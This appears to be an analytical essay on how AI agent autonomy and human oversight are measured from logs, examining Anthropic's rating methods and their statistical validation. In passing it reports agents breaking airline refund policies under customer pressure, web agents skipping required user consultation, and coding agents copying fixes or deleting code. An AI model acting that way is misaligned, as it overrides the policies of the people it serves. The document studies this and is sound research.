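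Scores on the two questions diverge when nobody is present and there is little to decide. The routine health checks that averaged 8.0 in February might well score 1 or 2 on the January item. The reverse can happen in a chat. Someone who asks Claude to name a bakery and plan its menu, then discusses every suggestion, has delegated many decisions while staying closely involved.

The January item's scale is also not entirely clear. Appel and colleagues describe it as running from active collaboration to full delegation. A person who asks for a translation has fully delegated the task, so a rater who took "full delegation" literally would give the request a high score. The low score makes sense only if the item measures how many decisions the task contains.

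The results also show that automation and autonomy differ in practice. In the API data, 64 per cent of exchanges were "directive", meaning that the user handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth, compared with 32 per cent of Claude.ai conversations. Yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. This may be because businesses use the API for tightly specified jobs, such as sorting emails into fixed categories.

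The difference in units could also explain the gap. Each API record is a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so it may leave out the message in which the user told Claude to use its own judgment. Anthropic could test this by cutting some Claude.ai conversations down to single exchanges and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the difference in units would account for at least part of the gap.

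The average Claude.ai conversation scored 3.4 on a five-point scale. Converting that to a ten-point scale would give 6.4, but the result still wouldn't be comparable with a February score, because the questions differ.

Appel and colleagues had Claude reason in writing before it rated autonomy and made two estimates of working time. They also tried this for their other new measures but kept it only where it substantially improved performance. This suggests that a quick impression of a log is a poor guide to how much the user delegated.

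### From single scores to published averages

After scoring the calls, Anthropic grouped similar ones and computed each group's mean. Very different sets of scores can have the same mean. Cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7, which could mean that nearly every trade scored 7 or 8. But 81 per cent could also have scored 9 and 19 per cent 2, because some agents trade on their own initiative and others place orders that a person dictates. Someone writing rules for trading agents would want to treat those two kinds of agent differently. Publishing the spread of scores along with the mean would show whether the group contains both kinds.

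How calls are grouped can also affect each group's average. If the grouping depends on words like "autonomously," which appears in the trading group's label, trades that look independent will go into that group and dictated ones will go elsewhere. The 7.7 would then be the average for trades selected for looking autonomous, and the average for all cryptocurrency trades by agents might be much lower. Grouping calls by subject alone would avoid this problem.

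Anthropic leaves out groups with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers. This helps protect privacy, since a description of an unusual task might identify the company behind it. It also means that a new kind of agent could make 50,000 calls and never appear in the results if only one company uses it.

New uses often start with a few customers, so the published groups are likely to miss the most novel deployments, including any that are unusually autonomous. If a use later spreads to enough customers, it will appear as a new group, even if the first customer has been running such agents for a year. A reader comparing two editions of the study could mistake the new group for a sudden change in how people use agents.

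Privacy also limits what anyone can check afterwards. Anthropic's researchers cannot read the API logs behind a score, so they can't judge from the trades whether 7.7 is reasonable. Outsiders see even less, since the main Claude.ai file from the January study contains totals and percentages. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) describes each row as one value for a combination of place and category. A researcher can use the file to compare countries, but not to have the same conversations rescored by another rater or with a clearer question.

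### What logs reveal about conduct

Even incomplete logs contain information that most agent benchmarks leave out, since those benchmarks report only whether the agent passed or failed each task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is not enough to judge an agent, because very different conduct can lead to the same result. A coding agent may fix a bug by understanding the problem or by copying the repair from the project's history. It may fail because of a small syntax error or because it deleted an entire branch of the code.

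Some of this conduct bears directly on autonomy. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that broke written policies on when they needed the user's input. An agent that skips a required question may still complete the task and get a full score, but the log shows that it never asked.

Their main case is the airline version of τ-Bench, for which they examined the logs of 13 models. The benchmark's usual score, pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of k attempts. They set k at 5 and estimated it as

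pass^5 = (1/T) Σ C(c_i, 5) / C(n_i, 5)

where T is the number of tasks, n_i is the number of attempts at task i, c_i is the number of successes, and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose 5 items from n. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task gets 56/252 for it, or about 22 per cent.

To find faulty tasks, the researchers first looked for ones that almost every agent failed and ones on which the more capable models did worse than the others. They then gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent's answer should have passed. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

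Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

Removing tasks that agents fail raises the average score, so the rise alone does not show that the original score was wrong. If all tasks count equally, the two figures imply that agents scored only about 1.6 per cent on the tasks the researchers removed. The manual check is better evidence that the original score was wrong, because its reason for removing each task did not depend on how badly agents had done on it.

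Errors like these would also distort the measure of autonomy that Wang and colleagues base on success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds on 84 per cent of sound five-step tasks, but half of the benchmark's five-step tasks are impossible to pass. Its measured success rate would be 42 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold for that level. Someone reading the logs could see that the tasks were at fault.

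The logs also showed a difference between agents with similar benchmark scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy at the customer's urging about four times as often, for instance by granting a refund or upgrade that the policy ruled out. This difference matters for autonomy because it shows whose instructions the agent follows when the company and the customer disagree. A single score for independence from "human instructions" would not capture it, since both the company and the customer give instructions.

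One objection to log analysis is that the language models it uses as judges may themselves score unreliably. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed piece of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This reply is convincing for judging whether an agent granted a refund that the policy forbids, but less convincing for rating an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, because the judge then has no specific behaviour to look for. Anthropic could ask a narrower question that anyone with the same log could check, such as whether the agent chose between options that its instructions left open.

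Kirgis and colleagues also recommend that researchers check that the log contains everything needed to answer the question, write down a procedure for assigning each label, and compare the labels with human judgments on logs not used to develop the procedure. In the airline study, Kirgis and colleagues had the full instructions and an official answer for each task, and could read any log. The API study had none of these advantages. To check a score of 7 for a real deployment as carefully, Anthropic would need the customer's permission to read the whole session and would need to ask the customer's staff what they reviewed after the agent had finished.

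## Errors made by the model that does the scoring

Anthropic cannot read most of the logs that Claude scores, so it has tested its raters mainly on the few it can read. It tested them differently for each of its three 2026 studies. None of the main texts contains an error rate for the autonomy measure itself, although the February and June studies have appendices with more details of the validation.

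### How Anthropic tested its raters

In January, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with those of one human researcher on a small set of Claude.ai conversations. They had permission to read these conversations because the users had given feedback on them. For API traffic, they used a mix of internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real use.

They kept a measure if it was "directionally accurate", which roughly means that higher scores go with more of the thing measured, even if individual scores differ from a human's. A comparison with only one researcher can't show how much two careful people would differ on the same conversation. When Claude and the researcher disagreed, Claude may have made a mistake, or the question may have had no clear answer.

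Appel and colleagues also checked some measures against outside data, but they report no such check for autonomy. Claude's estimates of working time correlate with how long software tasks actually took, and its estimates of the education needed to understand a prompt correlate with the education of workers in the matching occupations.

Directional accuracy is most useful when differences are large, and the January differences in autonomy could be very small. Requests about software development and requests about managing one's personal life both averaged 3.5 out of 5. People may give Claude equal latitude in both, or the rater's scores may barely distinguish between them. A bias of 0.2 points on one kind of request could create or hide a difference.

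In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge how well five language models interpreted interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained people also rated 60 of the interpretations. Claude's average scores for the five models followed the broad trend of the human ratings, but the size of the scores differed substantially. On single excerpts, some of Claude's scores went wrong mainly where the speaker's meaning was not literal. If autonomy ratings behave similarly, it may well be right to rank cryptocurrency trades above restaurant bookings, even though the trades' score of 7.7 is wrong.

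In February, Anthropic checked by hand whether Claude could tell if a human was involved in a tool call. Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, but it was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved. This yes-or-no judgment is separate from the autonomy score, but the two are probably related, since Anthropic's idea of high autonomy includes little human involvement. If Claude mistakes a forum post for a user's instruction, it may also give the action too low an autonomy score.

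The June study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), replaced the single score with a more concrete procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists the meaningful decisions in a Claude Code session, labels each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributes it to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

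Anthropic's best-known check from this study concerns a different label. Of the sessions that the rater classified as creating or modifying code, more than 90 per cent showed code changes in the telemetry. This figure needs to be compared with the rate in the other sessions. If 85 per cent of those also showed code changes, the label would add little information. Even a perfect result would confirm only that the code changed, because telemetry does not record who decided to change it.

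Anthropic also reports that its raters agreed with a stronger model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. Anthropic suggests that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. That may be true of the longest sessions, but a typical one has about four turns, and Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn. A person could read that in under an hour, though judging who made each decision might require knowing the project.

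The attribution method can also give a wrong result if the rater misses some of the decisions. Suppose the rater lists ten planning decisions and correctly attributes seven to the user. If it left out five choices that Claude made without comment, the user's true share is 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent instead of 70. To test for this, human readers would have to list the decisions themselves before seeing the rater's list.

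### How one-sided errors change the 73 per cent

Claude's errors about human involvement mostly go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out in a large sample. They could affect Anthropic's findings that 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop.

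Anthropic's footnotes are unclear about which figure is the upper bound. In one, it calls 80 per cent an upper bound on calls with "direct human oversight". But the 80 per cent includes agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions, which don't require anyone to oversee them. In another, it applies the caveat to estimates of human involvement in general. The caveat therefore fits the 73 per cent best, although the 80 per cent may also be somewhat inflated if Claude imagined some of the approvals.

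A standard correction for imperfect medical tests shows how much the error could matter. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of calls with a human that Claude labels correctly. Specificity, Sp, is the share of calls without a human that it labels correctly. If the true share of calls with a human is π, the observed share p is

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

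The main text gives neither sensitivity (Se) nor specificity (Sp). A sensitivity of 0.99 is a reasonable assumption, since Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human. Specificity is harder to guess and has a large effect.

| Assumed specificity | True share, if Claude reports 73 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 71 per cent |
| 0.80 | 67 per cent |
| 0.70 | 62 per cent |
| 0.50 | 47 per cent |

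If the specificity were 0.80, for example, 671 of 1,000 calls would have a human, and Claude would identify 664 of them. It would also wrongly report a human in 66 of the other 329, for a total of 730. These corrections account only for mistakes in reading the log, not for human review that the log omits.

The precision of the corrected figure depends much more on the validation sample than on the million tool calls. Suppose Anthropic's researchers examined 50 calls with no human involved and found that Claude had labelled 40 correctly. The estimated specificity would be 0.80, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. The corrected share could then range from about 61 to 70 per cent.

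Comparisons between groups can be more robust. Anthropic found human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. If errors are equally common in both groups, the true gap is larger than 20 points, because such errors narrow the measured gap. For errors to account for the whole gap, Claude would have to wrongly report human involvement in about 62 per cent of the simple calls that lack it, and never do so on complex tasks. That seems unlikely, so the direction of the difference is fairly safe even though both percentages are uncertain.

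*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports a one-sided error in its classifier, which looks for Reddit posts about agents that failed at delegated work. Averaged across categories, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but it finds only 66 per cent of the posts it should. Readers can use these figures to estimate that for every 100 posts flagged, roughly 144 should have been. Anthropic could make the same kind of correction possible by publishing a table comparing Claude's labels with the human ones.

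### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa, for two raters who assign categories, corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90 per cent of actions and each uses "low autonomy" and "high autonomy" equally often, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.80. In the earlier example, where each uses "low autonomy" nine times in ten and chance agreement is 82 per cent, the same 90 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

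Some researchers regard this drop as a fault in kappa. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports plain percentage agreement because its categories are very uneven. Its two human raters agreed 78 per cent of the time on average. Publishing the full table of labels would let readers compute whichever statistic they prefer.

Plain kappa is also a poor fit for a scale from 1 to 10, because it treats a 7 against an 8 as no better than a 2 against a 9. Krippendorff's alpha allows for the size of the difference:

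α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same action, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were paired at random. With squared differences, two raters who are always one point apart have a D_o of 1. If random pairs have an average squared difference of 8, alpha is about 0.88. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which is useful here because Claude may answer "not inferable".

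The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variance between actions by the total variance, including variance between raters, so it is lower when one rater is consistently more generous. Suppose one rater scores every action exactly two points higher than another does. Their ordinary correlation is 1. The gap adds a rater variance of 2, so if the true differences between actions have a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/6, or 0.67. The gap doesn't change the ranking, but it matters a good deal for a rule that applies to every agent scoring above 7.

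Caban proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or risk, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system can be deployed or complies with a rule. No fixed minimum can determine whether a score is good enough for a particular decision. Still, these values show that calling scores "directionally accurate" gives little information to someone who wants to use a score as a cut-off.

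Caban's survey of 55 papers also shows that agreement between raters depends on the question. Caban and three language models coded every paper. They agreed well on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected statistic, which can be read directly from the text (alpha = 0.834). They agreed less on whether a paper's statistics suited its design, which requires interpretation, as scoring autonomy does. The share of papers judged to fail that test ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 per cent, depending on the rater.

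Some published work validates narrower labels very thoroughly. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three people independently checked a model's labels for 15,610 items. Nearly all the labels described the purpose of a coding agent's action, and the average kappa was 0.929. It is easier to judge whether an agent is running a test or editing a file than how independently it is acting. We therefore can't assume the same agreement for autonomy scores, but the same procedure would work for checking them.

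Individual scores can have large errors even when a model's scores correlate highly with human ones. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, compared a model's time estimates with 34 human ones. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones. That is too imprecise for billing a client but may be fine for sorting tasks into short and long.

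### When raters make the same mistake

Raters who agree may all be wrong for the same reason. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three language models rated how 25 models behaved. The risk is clearest for verbosity, where the language models' average ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words in the responses, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Adding more model raters would not remove a tendency they share. Autonomy raters could similarly treat long logs as signs of independence.

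Agreement between people and models also varied by trait. It was highest for guardedness (0.63), which covers caution and refusals, and lowest for deference (0.25), with a mean of 0.51 across five traits. Deference, which here means staying within scope and withholding judgment, is the closest of the five to the opposite of autonomy. The confidence interval for deference ran from −0.21 to 0.59, so people and models may not have agreed on it at all. The study covered answers to ordinary prompts, not the actions of agents, so it is a reason for caution about autonomy scores but doesn't estimate their accuracy.

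Some of the disagreement came from the human raters. Single human ratings of the same response had an ICC between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the trait. Averaging the human ratings each model received, typically 37, raised reliability to between 0.31 and 0.62. That is a smaller gain than 37 ratings of one response would bring, probably because the ratings covered different prompts, and a model may be deferential on one and opinionated on another. An average over a group of tool calls has the same limitation if the calls come from quite different deployments.

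A scoring model may also judge a log by its own standards. Tang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which developers objected to what a coding agent had done. A manual check of 100 episodes showed that the model sometimes flagged conduct that did not meet its standards of good practice, even though the developer had not complained. It also cited files or actions that were not in the log as evidence against agents. When Tang and colleagues had the model check each claim against its evidence, it rejected 46 per cent of the 29,896 episodes. Human experts judged 93 per cent of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

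A rater would make the equivalent mistake with autonomy if it gave an agent a high score for not asking permission, even though the user had authorised the action an hour earlier. Requiring the rater to quote the relevant instruction, and then checking the quotation, would catch some of these cases.

Anthropic's API study has a further problem because Claude both made the tool calls and rated them. If an instruction leaves a choice open, the rater may see the agent's choice as the obvious way to follow it and score the action's autonomy too low. The bias could also go the other way, and Anthropic's main text includes no test for it. Contreras avoided the problem by not letting any model judge others from its own developer. Caban warns that evaluations that use one provider throughout are likely to overstate their validity.

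Researchers could test whether Claude is biased when it scores Claude agents by having Claude and a model from another developer rate logs from both Claude agents and other agents. Suppose Claude gives Claude agents an average of 5.0 and the outside model gives them 5.8, while the two raters give the other agents 5.5 and 5.6. Claude scores the other agents 0.1 lower than the outside model does, but it scores Claude agents 0.8 lower. The extra 0.7 would be evidence of a bias specific to Claude agents. The test would not reveal biases that both raters share, so people would also need to rate at least some of the logs.

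Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) combined model and human ratings in this way in *Stable Personas*. They asked seven language models to write about a workday as people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, and three of the same models then scored the accounts. The three raters had an ICC of 0.90, but the researchers noted that shared bias could produce such a figure, so they had five psychologists score 20 of the accounts. The average model and human ratings had an ICC of 0.95, though with only 20 accounts the confidence interval was wide, from 0.57 to 0.99. In a second experiment, agreement among the model raters fell from 0.83 after six turns of conversation to 0.69 after eighteen. This may be partly because the symptoms became fainter as the conversations went on, but the drop is still a reason to validate raters on long logs as well as short ones.

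### Separating the sources of error

A single agreement figure does not show whether scores vary because of the rater, the wording of the prompt or the particular run. Researchers can estimate how much each source contributes with generalizability theory, an extension of classical reliability theory. They would have several raters score each action in a sample, using several versions of the prompt on several occasions. The results might look like this, with invented but plausible numbers.

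| Source of variation in scores | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between actions | 2.0 |
| Some raters score everything higher | 0.3 |
| Some wordings raise every score | 0.2 |
| Raters disagree about particular actions | 0.6 |
| Wordings change the scores of particular actions | 0.4 |
| Everything else, including changes between occasions | 0.8 |

The errors in the second and third rows don't affect how actions rank, because they shift all scores together. For ranking, the reliability of one rating is therefore 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8), or 0.53. Running the same rater with the same prompt twelve times shrinks only the last term and raises reliability to 0.65. Using three raters with four wordings once each also takes twelve ratings, but it shrinks all three error terms and raises reliability to 0.85. For claims about absolute levels, the second and third rows also count, which lowers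 the reliability of this design to 0.79.

If the scoring model and its prompt overrate security work, they will tend to do so throughout the sample, so Anthropic's use of a million tool calls does not correct the error.

Some evidence suggests that the prompt affects the scores. The January autonomy rater improved when Claude reasoned in writing first, and for some other measures, such as task success, a simple prompt matched human ratings better than a detailed one. Anthropic has not reported in its main texts how much autonomy scores change when the same question is worded differently.

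*Stable Personas* includes a variance breakdown of this sort, but for the models that wrote the accounts, not for the raters. The assigned level of symptoms explained 89.5 per cent of the variance in the raters' scores, the choice of model 2.6 per cent, and the wording of the writer's instructions 0.6 per cent. The first figure is high partly because Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues deliberately chose levels that were far apart. Real tool calls may differ less from one another, in which case error would account for a larger share of the variance.

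The 0.6 per cent also understates the effect of wording on some scores, because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. For moderate symptoms, average scores on the 36-point scale ranged from 13.4 with one wording to 17.6 with another. For severe symptoms, the first wording gave slightly higher scores than the second. A study of autonomy scores should therefore estimate how wording affects scores for different kinds of action, as in the fifth row of the table, as well as its average effect.

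### Logs that outsiders could rate again

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's ratings on its private logs, but they can test similar prompts on public ones. The best candidate is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. It includes the users' messages and about 2 million tool calls. Roughly 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code, and the rest includes sessions with other agents such as OpenAI's Codex, so researchers could test whether Claude rates Claude Code's sessions differently from those of other agents.

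Baumann and colleagues have already done much of what an autonomy study would require. They wrote instructions for human labellers, measured how well the labellers agreed with each other, tested several models and prompt phrasings against the human labels, and used the best combination on the full dataset. Choosing a combination this way tends to overstate its agreement with the human labels a little, since some of its lead may be luck, so a fresh set of human labels would give a fairer estimate. Their labels cover session success, the user's style, the purpose of each prompt and whether the user pushed back, but not autonomy.

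A second dataset is less suitable. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. To protect privacy, they removed the users' messages and the text of tool inputs and outputs, keeping only lengths, times and similar facts, so outsiders can count the actions that follow each request but cannot judge who made the decisions.

Three other projects have reused SWE-chat, but none of them scored autonomy. Tang and colleagues labelled 5,785 of its sessions for conflicts between developers and agents. Their model's accuracy ranged from 96 per cent on whether a conflict was resolved to 64 per cent on how much damage it did. *SWE-Together* (2026) and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turned sessions into tests for coding agents.

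Anthropic could make such a study much easier. In June it ran its own raters on some SWE-chat sessions to find examples of novice and expert users. If it also released labels for each decision in a few hundred of these sessions, outsiders could compare them with human labels without seeing any private data. The results would apply mainly to coding by early adopters who work in public, so trading agents and automated health checks would need a separate test.

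## Whether different measures of autonomy agree

Raters who read the same log can make the same mistake, so agreement is more convincing between methods that have little in common, such as a rater's reading of the log and the approvals the software records automatically. Anthropic has published both kinds of measure, but it doesn't report a correlation between an autonomy score and a telemetry measure in its main texts.

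### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to judge whether different measures of a trait agree. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They include a second trait because a correlation between two measures of autonomy means little until we know how strongly each one correlates with measures of a different trait.

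In this invented example, a model rater scores coding sessions for autonomy and task complexity. Telemetry provides a second measure of autonomy, the share of actions that ran without approval, and one of complexity, the number of files the agent changed. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Autonomy, rater | Complexity, rater | Autonomy, telemetry | Complexity, telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
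| Autonomy, rater | (0.50) | | | |
| Complexity, rater | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Autonomy, telemetry | **0.35** | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Complexity, telemetry | 0.25 | **0.60** | 0.30 | (0.90) |

The figures in bold are the validity coefficients, the correlations between two measures of the same trait by different methods. Each has to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.25 and 0.20 here). It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.45 and 0.30).

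Complexity passes all three tests. Autonomy fails the third because the rater's autonomy score correlates more strongly with the same rater's complexity score (0.45) than with the telemetry for autonomy (0.35). The rater may be giving high autonomy scores to logs that look complicated. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, also requires the reliabilities to be the highest values in the table. The rater's autonomy score has a reliability of 0.50, which is too low to meet that requirement.

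Scores from language models can pass the first test and still fail the others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the matrix to simulated users with assigned personalities, measuring six traits by three methods. In 360 tests, 99 per cent of the validity coefficients were clearly above zero, but only 68 per cent met all three criteria. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity passed the harder comparisons only about 30 to 65 per cent of the time. A positive correlation between autonomy scores and telemetry would therefore be weak evidence of validity on its own.

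Many researchers check only one aspect of validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 cases in which researchers used language models to measure something. The researchers checked convergent validity in 38 cases and reported no validation in eight. In 28 of the other 42 cases, they checked only one aspect of validity.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a different method. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), language models from seven providers scored the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 constructs. Their scores agreed most on sentiment and innovation, and least on integrity and how specific the language was. The study treats this agreement as convergent validity, but language models reading the same transcript share most of their method, so their agreement is closer to reliability. Its comparison with traditional measures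 that use no language model is a better test. Contreras also compared fairly similar methods, in a matrix built from two questionnaires that language models answered about themselves.

### Correcting for noise

Two measures of the same thing may correlate weakly just because both are noisy. If their errors are unrelated, the errors increase the variance of each measure without adding to the covariance between them, so the observed correlation is too low. The standard correction for this attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

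r_corrected = r_xy / √(r_xx·r_yy)

In the example, the two autonomy measures correlate at 0.35 and have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, so the corrected correlation is 0.35 / √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. The same correction raises the correlation between the rater's two scores from 0.45 to 0.71, which is higher than 0.59, so autonomy still fails the last test.

The corrected correlation depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Running the same rater twice with the same prompt might give a reliability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the rater would repeat its habits. The corrected correlation would then fall to 0.47.

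The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This is reasonable when one measure comes from a rater and the other from telemetry, but less so when a rater gives both scores in one pass. Misreading the log could then distort both scores, which would make the 0.71 too high.

A high corrected correlation would show that two measures have much in common once noise is accounted for. But the correction does not remove noise from individual scores, so either measure could still be too imprecise to decide whether a particular trading agent needs a human to approve its orders.

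### Auto-approval and interruptions

Log-based indicators disagree most clearly in Claude Code. Experienced users auto-approve more, which suggests more autonomy, but they also interrupt more, which suggests less. Anthropic attributes both trends to users shifting from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

This explanation is plausible, but the change of setting probably can't account for the whole rise in interruptions. Full auto-approval rose from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, while interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. If the interruption rate depended only on whether auto-approve was on, and both kinds of session had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns with auto-approve on and 1 per cent with it off. Such a large gap seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also interrupt more under the same setting, perhaps because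 they have a better sense of when to step in or because they take on harder tasks, both of which Anthropic mentions.

The rise may also depend on counting interruptions per turn rather than per minute, because a long turn gives the user more time to interrupt than a short one. If turns averaged 45 seconds for new users and 90 seconds for experienced users, the two rates would mean that experienced users interrupted slightly less often per minute of the agent's work, once every 17 minutes compared with once every 15 for new users.

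Not every interruption reduces the agent's autonomy. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which clearly steers the work. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and a user who interrupts Claude because it has stopped responding isn't taking a decision away from it.

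The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasised how small the increase is. Even experienced users let about ten turns in eleven run without interrupting.

A different explanation is that auto-approval and interruption belong to different dimensions. Auto-approval is permission a user gives in advance, while interruption is control during the work, so a user could do a lot of both, or neither. To combine them, researchers would then need a formative model and a reason to count interruptions against autonomy at all.

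To settle this, researchers would need to know how often users of similar experience interrupt with auto-approve on and with it off. Users should interrupt much more often with it on if Anthropic's explanation is right, and about equally often if the two habits are unrelated.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This could mean that less intervention goes with more independence. The two results do not directly conflict, because the staff figures are counts per session over time and the public figures are rates per turn at different levels of experience.

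Anthropic's indicators also disagree when tasks get harder. On the API, human involvement is less common for complex tasks, which makes agents look more autonomous. In Claude Code, interruptions and clarifying questions from Claude both become more frequent, which makes the agent look less autonomous. Anthropic describes a clarifying question as Claude limiting its own autonomy but concedes in a footnote that asking is also a form of agency. A researcher therefore has to decide whether clarifying questions indicate more or less autonomy before using them as a measure.

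### The same indicators in other logs

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in an independent set of logs, the Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat. In those sessions, Claude asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

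The difference may come from the users, since SWE-chat covers early adopters who work in public. It may also come from different versions of Claude, or from how each team defined a clarifying question. Applying one definition to both sets of logs could narrow this down. For now, a lower rate of questions in one dataset is poor evidence that its agents have more autonomy.

Baumann and colleagues also measured the share of committed code that the agent wrote, which Anthropic's studies did not. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, a pattern they call vibe coding. In 25 per cent of sessions the human wrote all of it, and in the rest the human and the agent each wrote some.

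Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, however they and the agent divided the work. If the agent's share of the code and user intervention both tracked autonomy, users would have intervened much less when vibe coding. The most common type of user in those sessions was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. An agent can write nearly all the code while a person decides what the code should do.

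Pushback was also about ten times as common as interruption. A measure based only on interruptions would miss most of this steering, because users usually wait for the agent to finish before they object.

OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, look more consistent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents ran, how many a person ran at once, how long the requested tasks would take a human, and whether people used skills, which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. Heavy users scored higher on all four measures. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

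The amount of use could explain why these indicators seem to converge. Someone who sends 200 requests a week has many more chances to run three agents at once, or to submit a very long task, than someone who sends five. Correlations among people who send similar numbers of requests would be better evidence that the indicators measure the same attribute.

Johnston and colleagues are cautious about the simplest indicator, whether the system used a tool. Codex used tools in about 60 per cent of turns and the chatbot ChatGPT in 22 per cent. Codex's rate is higher, as expected, but some tool calls are part of ordinary conversation, and some agents do extensive work with few tools.

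### Who makes the decisions

In Anthropic's June study, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude's overall share of decisions is 55 per cent if the two types count equally and 40 per cent if planning counts four times as much.

Anthropic compares these shares with the number of actions Claude takes per turn. Claude takes about ten on average, about eight when users make over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. This comparison is the nearest thing to a validity coefficient in Anthropic's main texts, because it sets a measure based on a rater's judgment against a count.

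The comparison is between one extreme of the execution measure and the opposite extreme of the planning measure, so it does not show how strongly either measure relates to the number of actions across all sessions. Task size could also confound the comparison, because a large project may require more actions and leave more planning open even if the user is no more willing to delegate. More expert users also set off longer chains of actions, so user expertise could explain part of the difference.

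A more serious problem is that the two measures are not fully independent. The rater finds decisions by reading a log that contains Claude's actions, so it has more opportunities to list a decision by Claude in a turn with 16 actions than in a turn with eight, even if the user's instructions left the same amount open in both.

One way to avoid this would be to show the rater only the user's messages and ask how much the user leaves for Claude to decide. If those ratings also predicted the number of actions among tasks of similar size, the agreement could not come from the rater seeing more actions. The messages would not show every decision, so these ratings could check the full measure but not replace it.

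Anthropic presents the June measures as a complement to its earlier ones, which covered how long Claude runs and how often people approve its actions automatically. Both studies use interactive Claude Code sessions. A table of correlations between decision shares, auto-approval, interruptions and turn length in the same sessions would show which of them are correlated, without requiring new data about users.

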